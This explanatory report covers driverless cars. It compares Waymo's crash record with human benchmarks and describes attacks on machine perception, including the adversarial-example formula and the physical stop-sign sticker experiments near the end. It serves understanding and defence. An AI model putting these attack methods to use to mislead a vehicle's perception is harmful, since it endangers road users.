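# Self-driving cars: safety gains on the road and new openings for deliberate harm

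## How a driverless car reads the road, and how it can be deceived

A driverless car is a road vehicle that does all its own driving within set conditions, with no human ready to take over. Taxis are the most familiar kind, though driverless buses, lorries and delivery vehicles also exist. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had about 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and gave over 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

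Engineers and regulators classify such vehicles on the six-level scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 has no automation. At Level 1 the software either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both. At both levels a human driver watches the road throughout and stays responsible, and these functions are called driver assistance. At Level 3 the software drives and the human must take over on request. Level 4 is the driverless car, which NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator, describes as "system drives, you ride." Level 5, which nobody has deployed, would drive on any road in any conditions.

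The "set conditions" of Level 4 are the places, roads, speeds, hours and weather for which a maker designed the system. The industry calls these the operational design domain; this report calls them "operating conditions". SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. If a Level 4 car leaves its operating conditions, or a part fails, the software has to bring it to a stable stop, off the road where possible and in its lane if not. This is sound design, but it also means that anyone who can create enough trouble for the software can stop the car.

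Cars on sale to the public offer only driver assistance, according to *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a page by the NTSB, the US crash-investigation board, updated in April 2026. A good deal of the research on attacks concerns these cars. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", reviewed 48 attack studies. Two of the attacks on lane detection targeted OpenPilot and Autopilot, both driver-assistance products, and many other studies used recorded images with no vehicle at all. A consumer car may rely on cameras alone, so a trick that works on it could fail on a driverless taxi with more kinds of sensor. However, the consumer car has a driver who can brake.

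### From the sign to the brake

Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of microphones on its sixth-generation vehicles, with overlapping views out to 500 metres. Waymo (2020) says the previous generation could already identify a stop sign from further away than that. At 30 miles an hour, a driverless taxi that identifies a stop sign from 500 metres away has more than half a minute before it reaches the sign.

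The cameras capture colour, shape and lettering, including the word on the sign. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and produces a cloud of points that locates the sign, the kerb and any pedestrian in three dimensions. Radar measures the distance and speed of other traffic and keeps working in rain and snow, while the microphones pick up sirens. Waymo (2026) also reports changes to its lidar that avoid distortion near highly reflective signs, so an ordinary road sign can distort a sensor's readings without deliberate tampering.

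The car also needs to know where it is. Satellite positioning gives a rough location, and motion sensors update the estimate when the signal drops out. According to the trade publication Automotive Dive, Waymo's vehicles then find their precise location by matching live sensor data against detailed maps. These maps can include stop lines, so the software can plan for a stop before any camera detects the sign.

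Perception is the software that turns this data into a list of objects, lanes, signs and signals. For each thing it finds, a camera model typically outputs a box around part of the image, a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score such as 0.97. Sensor fusion combines the sensors' outputs into one estimate, and Khan and colleagues describe two ways of doing it. Early fusion merges the raw or lightly processed data before looking for objects. Late fusion finds objects separately in each sensor's data and then matches them, for example by treating a lidar box and a camera box as one object if they overlap by more than a set amount.

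From there the software predicts what everyone else will do (will the cyclist on the left cross first?) and plans a path and a speed: slow down, halt at the line, wait, go. Control software turns the plan into movement. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, write the whole chain as

$$y_t = A(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is everything the sensors deliver at time $t$, $A$ is the driving system, and $y_t$ is the resulting steering, throttle and brake. In their simulator this happens 20 times a second. The notation leaves out one thing, which is that braking now changes what the cameras record a moment later. A test that includes this feedback is a closed-loop test, and a test on stored photographs is not.

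The feedback is one reason a perception error does not always cause a crash. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) give two others in *SoK*, an earlier review of 53 papers. The missed object may still be far enough away to be detected in time, or the software that tracks objects from one frame to the next may keep tracking it while detection fails. If the camera model loses the stop sign for a tenth of a second at 200 metres, probably nothing happens, but if it loses the sign for the whole approach and no map supplies the stop line, the taxi may fail to stop.

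Makers differ on how separate these stages should be. When Shen and colleagues wrote, most commercial systems used separate modules because engineers could more easily debug them and add fixed safety rules. Waymo now trains its large components together, using errors in the final driving decision to correct the perception stage as well. Its system still keeps an explicit list of objects, and a separate onboard layer checks each planned path, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

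### When the car needs advice

When the software can't handle a scene, such as a temporary stop sign that a road crew has propped against a van or an object lying across the lane, the car can send a request to remote assistance staff, who advise it over a network but don't steer it. In SAE International's example, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

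In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time, or one for every 43 vehicles. The driving software can reject their suggestions, and they do not watch the cars continuously, so they would not notice a missed stop sign in time to intervene.

Companies differ in how they use remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an inquiry into seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. None of the seven would disclose how often staff help. Remote staff can introduce errors as well as catch them. The inquiry cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

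### Narrow competence

The empty bag is a mild case of a general weakness. Engineers train a model on a very large number of labelled images, adjusting it until its answers match the labels, rather than writing down what a stop sign looks like. The model learns to rely on whatever statistical regularities predicted the label in those images, such as a red colour, eight sides, a certain height, or perhaps some texture that no engineer had in mind.

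Drivers also know that towns put stop signs at junctions, that a stop sign in the back of a lorry is cargo, that one printed on a T-shirt doesn't require anyone to stop, and that one covered in stickers is still a stop sign. This knowledge lets them dismiss an odd sight even if they have never seen it before. A model that has learned only the regularities in its training data may be unable to do this.

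A car that can be deceived may still drive well. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) estimate in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes is 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. But a driving system can be excellent in situations that resemble its training data and unreliable in others, and it is hard to know in advance which situations those are.

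Makers are trying to supply the missing knowledge. Alongside its fast perception module, Waymo runs a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, which it trained using Google's Gemini. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lanes around it may be clear, so a list of objects gives no reason to stop, but the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains why such a model is not enough on its own: it can respond slowly, misjudge positions, overlook objects and report some that are not there. The model should help with unusual scenes that nobody staged to deceive the car, such as the fire. It is less clear whether it would help as much with scenes arranged to mislead the cameras.

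### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model misreads it. The standard way to define one is as the solution to a maximisation problem:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, say a camera image of a stop sign, and $y$ is the correct answer. The model is $f$. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The attacker adds a change $\delta$, and $\varepsilon$ caps its size. In words: of all the changes small enough to fit under the cap, find the one that makes the model most wrong. The altered image $x+\delta$ is the adversarial example. (In practice an attacker does not need the true maximum. Any change that produces the wrong answer will do.)

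Engineers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its error, $L$, on a fixed set of images. An attacker leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the image to increase $L$. The changes can be tiny because thousands of them push the answer in the same direction and their effects add up, whereas random specks of the same size would rarely matter.

Researchers often measure the size of a change to an image by the largest change to any single pixel value. Sahu and colleagues used caps of 4 and 8 for one of their attacks. If those are steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the larger cap allows a change of about 3 per cent, which most people would not notice.

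On a real street, an attacker cannot edit the pixels in the camera image without breaking into the car. The attacker must instead change the scene, or the light and other signals that reach the sensors, and the change has to keep working as distance, angle and weather vary. Researchers therefore often allow the change to be noticeable but confine it to an area, such as the face of a sign. A passer-by might find the sign odd but would still read it correctly.

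### Goals, knowledge, access and routes

Security researchers assess a system's safety against a specific threat model rather than against attacks in general. A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can reach.

An attacker may want to cause a collision, make the car break a traffic rule, leave it stuck in the road or obtain a passenger's private data. Attacks on perception have two common intermediate goals. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it detect something that is not there.

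An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's full design and internal numbers, grey-box if the attacker has some of this information, and black-box if the attacker has none. Of the attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed, two-thirds were white-box and only 9 per cent were black-box. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a typical combination in which the attacker has full knowledge of the perception model but no inside knowledge of the rest of the car. Few people outside a robotaxi company have its perception model, so a real attacker would more likely try a transfer attack, which means designing the attack on a model they can study and hoping it also works on the car's model.

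*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) separates physical access to exposed sensors and the objects around a car from privileged access to its data, models and software. A teenager who wants to make a taxi stall and can reach only the street poses a very different threat from an engineer with a stolen password, so evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

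An attacker can cause harm by three routes, one of which is deceiving the sensors. This can be done by altering the scene or by spoofing, which means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it processes as real. Researchers have studied this route far more than any other. In Khan and colleagues' review, 41 of the 48 studies involve tampering with sensor input.

An attacker can exploit the car's predictable behaviour without causing a false reading. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) examines attacks that use only ordinary objects, such as dumped cardboard boxes and bicycles parked at the roadside. Even if the car correctly identifies every object, an over-cautious planner may keep it from moving. In the literature up to 2021, Shen and colleagues found no study of attacks on prediction or planning. That gap reflects what researchers chose to work on, so it is weak evidence about which attacks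 are likely.

The remaining route is to break into the software or the network. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that the controller area network, which links a car's internal computers, has no built-in check on who sent a message. It also reports that researchers compromised a 2014 Jeep Cherokee and reached its critical systems. That Jeep had a human driver, but connected cars at every level of automation share the weakness. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes false messages from other vehicles or roadside equipment, and commands injected directly into the controls. A driverless car also has a remote-assistance link that needs protection, and there is no one at the wheel to resist a false command.

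People who accept all of this still disagree about what to worry about. Some think removing the human driver removes the largest danger, because drink, fatigue and distraction cause far more harm on the road than attackers do. Others think machine perception gives attackers new openings, because a car can miss a real object, or brake for one that isn't there, when a person would not be fooled. A third group thinks ordinary sabotage matters more than crafted deception, because people can stop or damage a driverless car with everyday objects and no knowledge of how its models work.

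## The view that removing the human driver removes the largest danger

The case for removing the human driver starts with the number of people who die on the road. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports that traffic crashes in the United States killed 39,254 people in 2024 and injured about 2.4 million more. Deaths fell to an estimated 36,640 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives the agency's estimate for the first half of 2026 as 16,750, which is still about 93 deaths a day.

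Many of these deaths involve things that driving software doesn't do. In 2024, 30 per cent occurred in crashes where at least one driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more, 29 per cent in crashes where police recorded speeding, and 8 per cent in crashes with a distracted driver. Less than 2 per cent involved a drowsy driver, though police probably miss much drowsiness and distraction because no blood test detects either. The shares overlap because drunk drivers often speed. Of the 41,912 drivers of passenger vehicles in fatal crashes that year, 32 per cent were drunk, speeding or both. Some of them would have crashed anyway, so the shares are upper limits on what sober and law-abiding driving would prevent.

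Some of the harm human drivers do is deliberate. In 2024, 2,758 people died in crashes from which a driver fled, including a quarter of all pedestrians killed that year. An unknown number might have lived if the driver had stayed and called for help. A driverless car has no driver with a criminal record to hide or another reason to flee, and its cameras record the crash. Road rage should also disappear, at least from cars without drivers. NHTSA's overview has no category for road rage, so its share of deaths is harder to estimate.

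Two cases show the limits of this argument. People in other cars can still lose their tempers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes an SUV that cut off a Waymo, reversed into it, pulled forward and reversed into it again. The company behind a driverless car may also have reasons to hide a crash. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it pulled over. NHTSA later reached a consent order with Cruise because the company had not fully reported what happened.

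The Cruise crash also shows why listing human failings isn't enough to establish that removing the driver makes cars safer. Software that never drinks may still make mistakes that no person would, so the view depends on measured crash rates. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for anyone to calculate a meaningful rate.

### Waymo's record and the human benchmark

Waymo reports on 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. By this comparison, its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death (55 fewer), 82 per cent fewer involving any injury (841 fewer), and 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag deployed (357 fewer). That means they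 had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death, when 58 were expected, and a little over 180 involving any injury, when about 1,020 were expected. The counts include crashes that other people caused.

The expected numbers come from a human benchmark. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then divides the number of vehicles in crashes by the number of miles.

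Counting the vehicles in crashes instead of the crashes themselves makes a large difference to the crash rate. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's fleet total counts its own vehicles in crashes, so the fair comparison is with the rate per driver. Comparing it with the rate that counts each crash once would make Waymo look about twice as dangerous as it is.

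Waymo then adjusts for location, because drivers crash more often in dense city centres, where robotaxis do much of their driving. It weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of its own miles that it drives there. It can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the comparison doesn't cover driving in snow.

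The last step corrects for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes. If so, the police count is 68 per cent of the true number, and dividing by 0.68 raises it by almost half. The corrected human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo:

$$1 - \frac{0.67}{3.77} \approx 82\%$$

The correction helps Waymo, but without it the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, fewer of which should go unreported.

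Another weakness of the serious-injury figure is that it rests on very few events. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If two missing reports confirmed serious injuries, the count would rise from three to five, which would still be 91 per cent below the benchmark.

Results vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against a benchmark of 404, and in seven that injured pedestrians, against 93. The improvement is smaller in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against 169. One would expect this if the cars rarely hit anyone but can do little about the driver behind. The overall results have stayed steady as the fleet has grown. At 220 million miles, in March 2026, the reductions were 94 per cent for serious injuries and 82 per cent for all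 injuries, according to Waymo (2026). Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said in the same announcement that the consistency between cities strengthens the conclusions.

Freeways are a real gap in the evidence, since Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026. Rural roads are also missing, and 41 per cent of US road deaths in 2024 happened on them. Quartz (2026) notes a similar objection from analysts, that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads it has already mapped. Good results in five cities are some reason to expect good results elsewhere, but nobody has measured how the cars perform outside those cities.

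A crash in October 2025 shows another gap in Waymo's comparison with human drivers. A routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101, near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV tried to drive round it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact, even on city streets, because police databases do not list vehicles that were not hit. The same rule applies to human drivers, but if driverless cars stop in bad places more often than people do, the comparison will miss some of the resulting harm.

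A crash rate also leaves out dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether Waymo's cars still pass stopped school buses after a recall meant to prevent it.

### An independent count

Waymo chose the methods behind these figures, so a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US motor insurers fund, carries particular weight. This is the study by Teoh and colleagues that found a 68 per cent lower crash rate. Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding an estimate of them to the human total. Teoh and colleagues instead removed from the driverless total the crashes that an ordinary person would not have reported.

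The researchers began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Merging duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. The researchers then read the written account of each incident and excluded those that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car, which left 736 incidents.

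For each of these, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. They answered yes, no or maybe. An airbag deployment always counted as a yes, while a person who complained of pain and then left the scene probably had not been in a police-reportable crash. Two of the three authors had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They counted all 159 crashes marked yes or maybe.

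Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same metropolitan areas had 4.06 per million, based on roughly 900,000 vehicles in police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles. These two rates give the 68 per cent reduction, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. For crashes that injured someone, Waymo's rate was 81 per cent lower.

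| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

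The Austin result, which IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports, is based on two crashes. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so the result is no evidence of a problem in Austin. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

In San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes, while the IIHS figure for the same outcome is about 76 per cent. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of human drivers for comparison. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate, and comes to 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is weighted towards the dense streets where its cars drive most, and comes to 6.71, or about 4.6 without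 the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's choice seems closer to the driving its cars do, but the size of the reduction still depends on where the analyst draws the boundary.

The IIHS result depends just as heavily on how the authors read the reports. Before they judged severity, there were 372 incidents involving Waymo cars without a driver. Counting all of them would put Waymo's rate at 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the authors marked as clearly worth reporting would put it at 0.5. For Waymo merely to match human drivers, about 45 per cent of the incidents that the authors dismissed would have to have been worth reporting. Across all the companies, 16 per cent of the dismissed incidents had some sign of police involvement. Adding that share back still leaves Waymo's rate about 44 per cent below the human one. The finding that Waymo's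 rate is lower therefore looks secure, though the exact size of the gap is less certain.

Waymo's cars also seem to have spent more of their time than human drivers on slow streets, where crashes do less damage. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or lower, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes, and none happened where it was above 45. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so the authors could not adjust for this difference.

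The study's funding and judgements were independent of Waymo, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the crash reports. Two of the authors had also written a checklist of research methods with Waymo staff. NHTSA can take action against a company that misreports crashes, which gives Waymo a strong reason to report them accurately. It has no such power over the mileage figures, because no federal rule requires companies to publish them.

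### Empty cars

A robotaxi often travels empty on its way to a passenger or a depot, so a crash can't injure anyone inside it. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count, 31 were empty. Only six of those 31 were in crashes that involved an injury or an outcome unclear from the reports, compared with 15 of the 33 cars with people inside.

This explains part of the fall in injuries, but not the 68 per cent fall in crashes of all kinds. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the occupied cars' did, there would have been about 29 injury or unclear crashes instead of 21, and Waymo's rate would still be about two-thirds below the human rate for the same categories. Waymo also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag deployments fell by the same 82 per cent as injuries.

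Having fewer people in harm's way also benefits the public, unless the empty trips add a lot of traffic. At 18 per cent of the human injury-crash rate, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before total injury crashes rose. This calculation does not apply to trips that replace a bus ride or a walk, because they take no human driver off the road.

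### Insurance claims and better drivers

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. People file liability claims when they blame the insured vehicle for harm, so claims follow responsibility more closely than crash counts do. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to study the company's claims. Over the first 3.8 million miles, property-damage claims were 76 per cent below the human rate and there were no bodily-injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims.

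The injury figure is again based on a small number of claims. In January 2025, NBC Bay Area reported that Waymo expected to pay out on only two past collisions that had caused injuries. The property-damage figure is more reliable because it is based on more claims.

The later Swiss Re study also partly answers the objection that average drivers are too low a standard. Waymo's cars are new, while many people drive old cars without automatic emergency braking. When Swiss Re compared Waymo only with vehicles from the 2018 to 2021 model years, the reductions hardly changed, at 86 per cent for property damage and 90 per cent for bodily injury, so newer equipment explains little of the gap.

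Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder, because nobody records how many miles they drive. National death figures allow a rough estimate. Removing every death linked to alcohol, speeding, distraction or drowsiness would leave about 31 per cent of deaths, assuming that no death belongs to more than one group. Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes is about 5 per cent of its human benchmark. The comparison is loose, because it sets deaths nationwide against serious injuries on city streets, but it suggests that Waymo would be safer than careful drivers as well as average ones. Professional drivers are another useful comparison, since many robotaxi passengers would otherwise take an ordinary taxi. Waymo says that no public data set covers these drivers' crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

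The right benchmark depends on the question. Teoh and colleagues point out that a crash rate below the human average does not make a vehicle "safe", because that average includes drunk and aggressive drivers. But someone deciding whether to allow robotaxis in a city has reason to use the average, since those drivers are on the road today. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly better than average drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

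### Who caused the crashes

The crash rates above include crashes regardless of fault, which has to be determined from the individual reports. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes involving a Waymo without a human driver.

Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that each injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In 24 more, someone hit the Waymo from another direction. Two, including the one on US 101, involved no contact with the Waymo. Responsibility was mixed or unclear in the remaining four, including a collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica, in which the Waymo braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour before impact. In Understanding AI's earlier review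 of 45 serious crashes, *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, the clearest case of Waymo being at fault was a crash in which a wheel came off.

Sudden braking by Waymo's cars does not appear to be a large problem, despite the many collisions from behind. If it were, other drivers would run into Waymos more often than into each other. Teoh and colleagues found that they did so about 40 per cent less often, although with only 13 such crashes the confidence interval just includes no difference. A couple of the 78 crashes may have followed braking for something that was not there. Both reviews also rely on Waymo's own descriptions, which are probably accurate about speeds and positions, but Waymo may be less forthcoming about whether a stop was necessary.

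### What the record can show about deaths

Deaths are the main reason for the view, and they are where the evidence is thinnest. Fatal crashes are so rare that even a dangerous fleet could go a long way without one. If they happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

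$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no fatal crash in 271.3 million miles, one could say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of fatal crashes was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

However, Waymo's cars have been in three fatal crashes, none of which was considered the Waymo's fault, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026). *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a page by a Texas injury lawyer, describes the crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver set off a collision from behind in standstill traffic, and an empty Waymo was among the vehicles involved. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and a second car then struck the rider. Police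 later linked the second car's driver to a pending hit-and-run charge. In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a man crossing the road and threw him against an empty Waymo in the opposite lane.

The first two crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles. The third happened after June, in a city that the total doesn't include. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's mileage would have included about six fatal crashes, and there were two. This is encouraging but inconclusive, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time.

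Nobody has yet established that a Waymo has caused a fatal crash. Reyes cautions that nobody has ruled it out either, and the hit-and-run charge in Tempe does not explain why the motorcycle hit the Waymo. If Waymo has caused none, the upper limit on its rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles. The United States had 36,297 fatal crashes in 2024 over 3.3 trillion miles, which is also 1.1 per 100 million. If one driver caused each of them, human drivers cause fatal crashes at about that rate. Waymo's record is therefore only just long enough that it could show Waymo causes fewer deaths per mile than human drivers do, and this comparison does not adjust for the freeways and rural roads in the national figure.

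Showing that Waymo causes 80 per cent fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would take about 1.4 billion miles in which it caused none. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo was driving in June 2026, reaching that total would take roughly five more years, or less if its fleet grows.

Until then, the argument about deaths must rely on other evidence. The best is the large fall in serious injuries, since many deaths result from the same kinds of crash. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is weaker evidence than miles on the road because Waymo ran the test itself, on crashes that had already happened.

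### Other fleets

These results may not hold for other companies' cars. Cruise had 41 police-reportable crashes without a human driver in the IIHS data, nearly all of them in 2023, the year it stopped driverless operation. It published no usable mileage, so its crash rate can't be compared with Waymo's. The Cruise car was judged to be, or possibly to be, the main contributor in 22 per cent of its crashes, compared with 16 per cent for Waymo. With so few crashes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

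Zoox, which runs robotaxis in Las Vegas, had 10 police-reportable crashes in the same data, including those with a human supervisor on board. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025, soon after it began service in Austin, and none from August 2025 until Understanding AI's review in April 2026. Its fleet was much smaller than Waymo's and it redacts most of the important details in its reports, so its record is weak evidence of how safe its cars are. Chinese operators such as Baidu also run large fleets, but the US reporting rules don't cover their cars in China, and neither the IIHS study nor Waymo's comparison includes them.

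Crash counts are easy to misread without mileage. Reyes finds 1,434 separate crashes of automated vehicles in NHTSA's file for June 2025 to July 2026, and Waymo's cars were in 1,200 of them. Waymo may have the most crashes only because it drives the most, so the count does not show that it is the most dangerous operator. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every company to report its mileage by month and place, separating miles driven with a human supervisor from those driven without one.

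## The view that machine perception gives attackers new openings

A crash record measures how a self-driving car handles ordinary traffic. Security researchers study whether an attacker can arrange a scene that the car's software would misread but a human driver would not.

A vandal who wants a human driver to miss a stop sign has to remove it, cover it or turn it round, and other people at the junction will probably notice. An attack on machine perception can mislead the car's software while leaving the sign legible to people. Pedestrians and other drivers then expect the car to stop, and nobody has a reason to report the sign. Any such attack should therefore be judged against what a human driver would have seen in the same place. Cameras are the natural target because no other sensor on the car detects both colour and lettering.

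### Why one photograph is not enough

Fooling a model by altering a stored image is fairly easy by now. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compute, in a single step, an image change that people can't see but that sends a driving model's planned path off course. The paper reports that these changes also work on models that weren't used to design them. But the attack requires editing the recorded image, which an attacker on the street can't reach.

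*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists several things besides changing distance, angle and light that can spoil a printed pattern. The camera may not pick up very small changes. A digital attack can alter the whole picture, but an attacker on the street controls only the sign, not the trees and sky behind it. Printers also get some colours wrong.

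An optimiser that works from one photograph fits the pattern to its exact pixels, so the pattern can fail when seen from a few steps to the left. A car also takes many pictures as it approaches a junction. Eykholt and colleagues expect the software to take a majority vote over several frames, in which case a single misreading would not change the result.

They overcame this by optimising over many views at once:

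$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \lambda\,\|M\delta\| \;+\; P(\delta) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[L\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^{*}\big)\Big]$$

Each $x_i$ is a different picture of the same kind of sign, and $\mathbb{E}_i$ averages over them. The mask $M$ confines the change $\delta$ to chosen parts of the sign, and $T_i$ shifts, shrinks and tilts it to match the sign in picture $i$. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises large changes, and $P$ penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term is small when the model $f$ gives the attacker's chosen wrong label $y^*$ in most of the pictures. Some of the pictures were real photographs taken from different distances and angles, and the researchers made others by cropping, brightening and distorting them.

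A pattern that has to work in all those views can't rely on fine detail, so people can usually see it. Attackers therefore try to make it look innocent instead of hiding it.

### The altered stop signs

In the best-known demonstration, an older one, Eykholt and colleagues built two sign classifiers, one for 17 kinds of US sign and one mainly for German signs, and put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They had full knowledge of both models. In the laboratory, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The US classifier labelled it "speed limit 45" in all 15 photographs.

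For the drive-by test, the researchers fixed a phone to a car and filmed the approach from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles an hour, checking every tenth frame. One classifier labelled the altered stop sign as a speed limit in 84.8 per cent of those frames, though it recognised an unaltered sign in every frame. The other classifier made the same error in 80 per cent of the laboratory positions and 87.5 per cent of the drive-by frames. In two of the 15 laboratory positions the error was narrow, with confidence in "speed limit 45" less than ten percentage points above confidence in "stop".

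A car needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene, but the experiment tested only classifiers, which name the object in a picture that has already been cropped. Eykholt and colleagues did the cropping by hand. When they cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in view, the share of pictures given the intended wrong label fell to 70 per cent for one classifier and 60 per cent for the other, though nearly all the labels were still wrong.

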